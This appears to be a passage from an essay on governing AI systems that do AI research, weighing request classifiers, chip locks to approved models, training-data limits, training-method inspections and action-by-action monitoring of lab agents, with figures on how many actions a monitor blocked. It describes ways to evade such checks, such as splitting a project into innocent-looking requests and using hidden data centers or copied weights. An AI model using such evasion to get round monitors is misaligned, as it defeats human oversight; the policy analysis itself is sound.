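One way to limit AI research done by AI systems is to screen their use with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It would check what users ask a model, which tools the model uses and what it answers, and would block forbidden research. AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that every request is screened would be much harder. Users could also disguise a project by splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. For example, a hospital programmer and someone improving a language model might use identical words to ask for one subtraction to be removed from a normalization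 function, which is roughly the change that turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

Inspectors could instead prevent AI chips from running any model that is not on an approved list. Scher prefers this to a list of banned models because nobody can reliably show that an unfamiliar model can't do research. To get a model approved, a developer might filter research material out of its training data, train it to refuse research tasks, or try to remove what it has learned about research. None of these techniques is reliable yet. The closest precedent for restricting chips this way is the software locks on films and music, which people have routinely broken.

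The most thorough option is not to build models that can do AI research. As an example, Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set level on tests of research ability. But a low score doesn't prove that a model can't do research. A model trained on so little code would presumably also be bad at programming, which would make it less useful to the millions of people who write ordinary software. The restriction would also come late, and Barnett thinks that once a dangerous model exists, its owner may have no way to convince other governments that every copy is gone, even after deleting them all.

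Checking the methods used in large training runs, as MIRI's draft treaty would require, avoids some of these problems. An inspector who finds an unapproved method in the code doesn't need to know whether a person or a model invented it. These checks would prevent developers from using secret discoveries in the largest data centers, but not in hidden ones.

### Watching machines instead of people

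Scher argues that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. At Anthropic, for example, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and a monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to a person. Few researchers would tolerate an employer that approved their every keystroke, and no court has held that a program has a right to privacy. Confining a model to a building also does not separate it from family, whereas Russia separated Lev Bartik from his sick father.

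This argument works well for agents that a company runs on its own code. It is weaker for models that the public uses, because monitoring them means reading what people write to them, which may concern an illness, a lawsuit or an unpublished discovery. Scher proposes that automated systems report only suspected violations and keep everything else private. This would help if officials could be trusted not to change what the systems look for, but a classifier built to find AI research could be retrained to find political dissent without users noticing.

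Blocking answers also limits what people can learn. Someone who asks a model to explain a training method is seeking information, which Article 19 of the ICCPR protects, and a government order to block the answer would resemble the prior restraints in the encryption cases. Even a very good classifier would block many harmless requests. If a service handled a billion harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked one in 10,000, it would block 100,000 of them daily.

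Monitoring also covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, since a hidden project could use them both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas. This is made worse because AI researchers, unlike human experts, are easy to copy, so a government that seized a computer running one could not know how many copies were running elsewhere. Better security at AI companies would make weights harder to steal, though Scher doubts it would stop a determined state.

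Governments would still have to watch people to find hidden chips and stolen copies of AI systems, using whistleblowers, informants, intercepted messages and bank records. The more chips go unmonitored, the more governments would need these methods, and the less liberty they would preserve by regulating machines instead of people.
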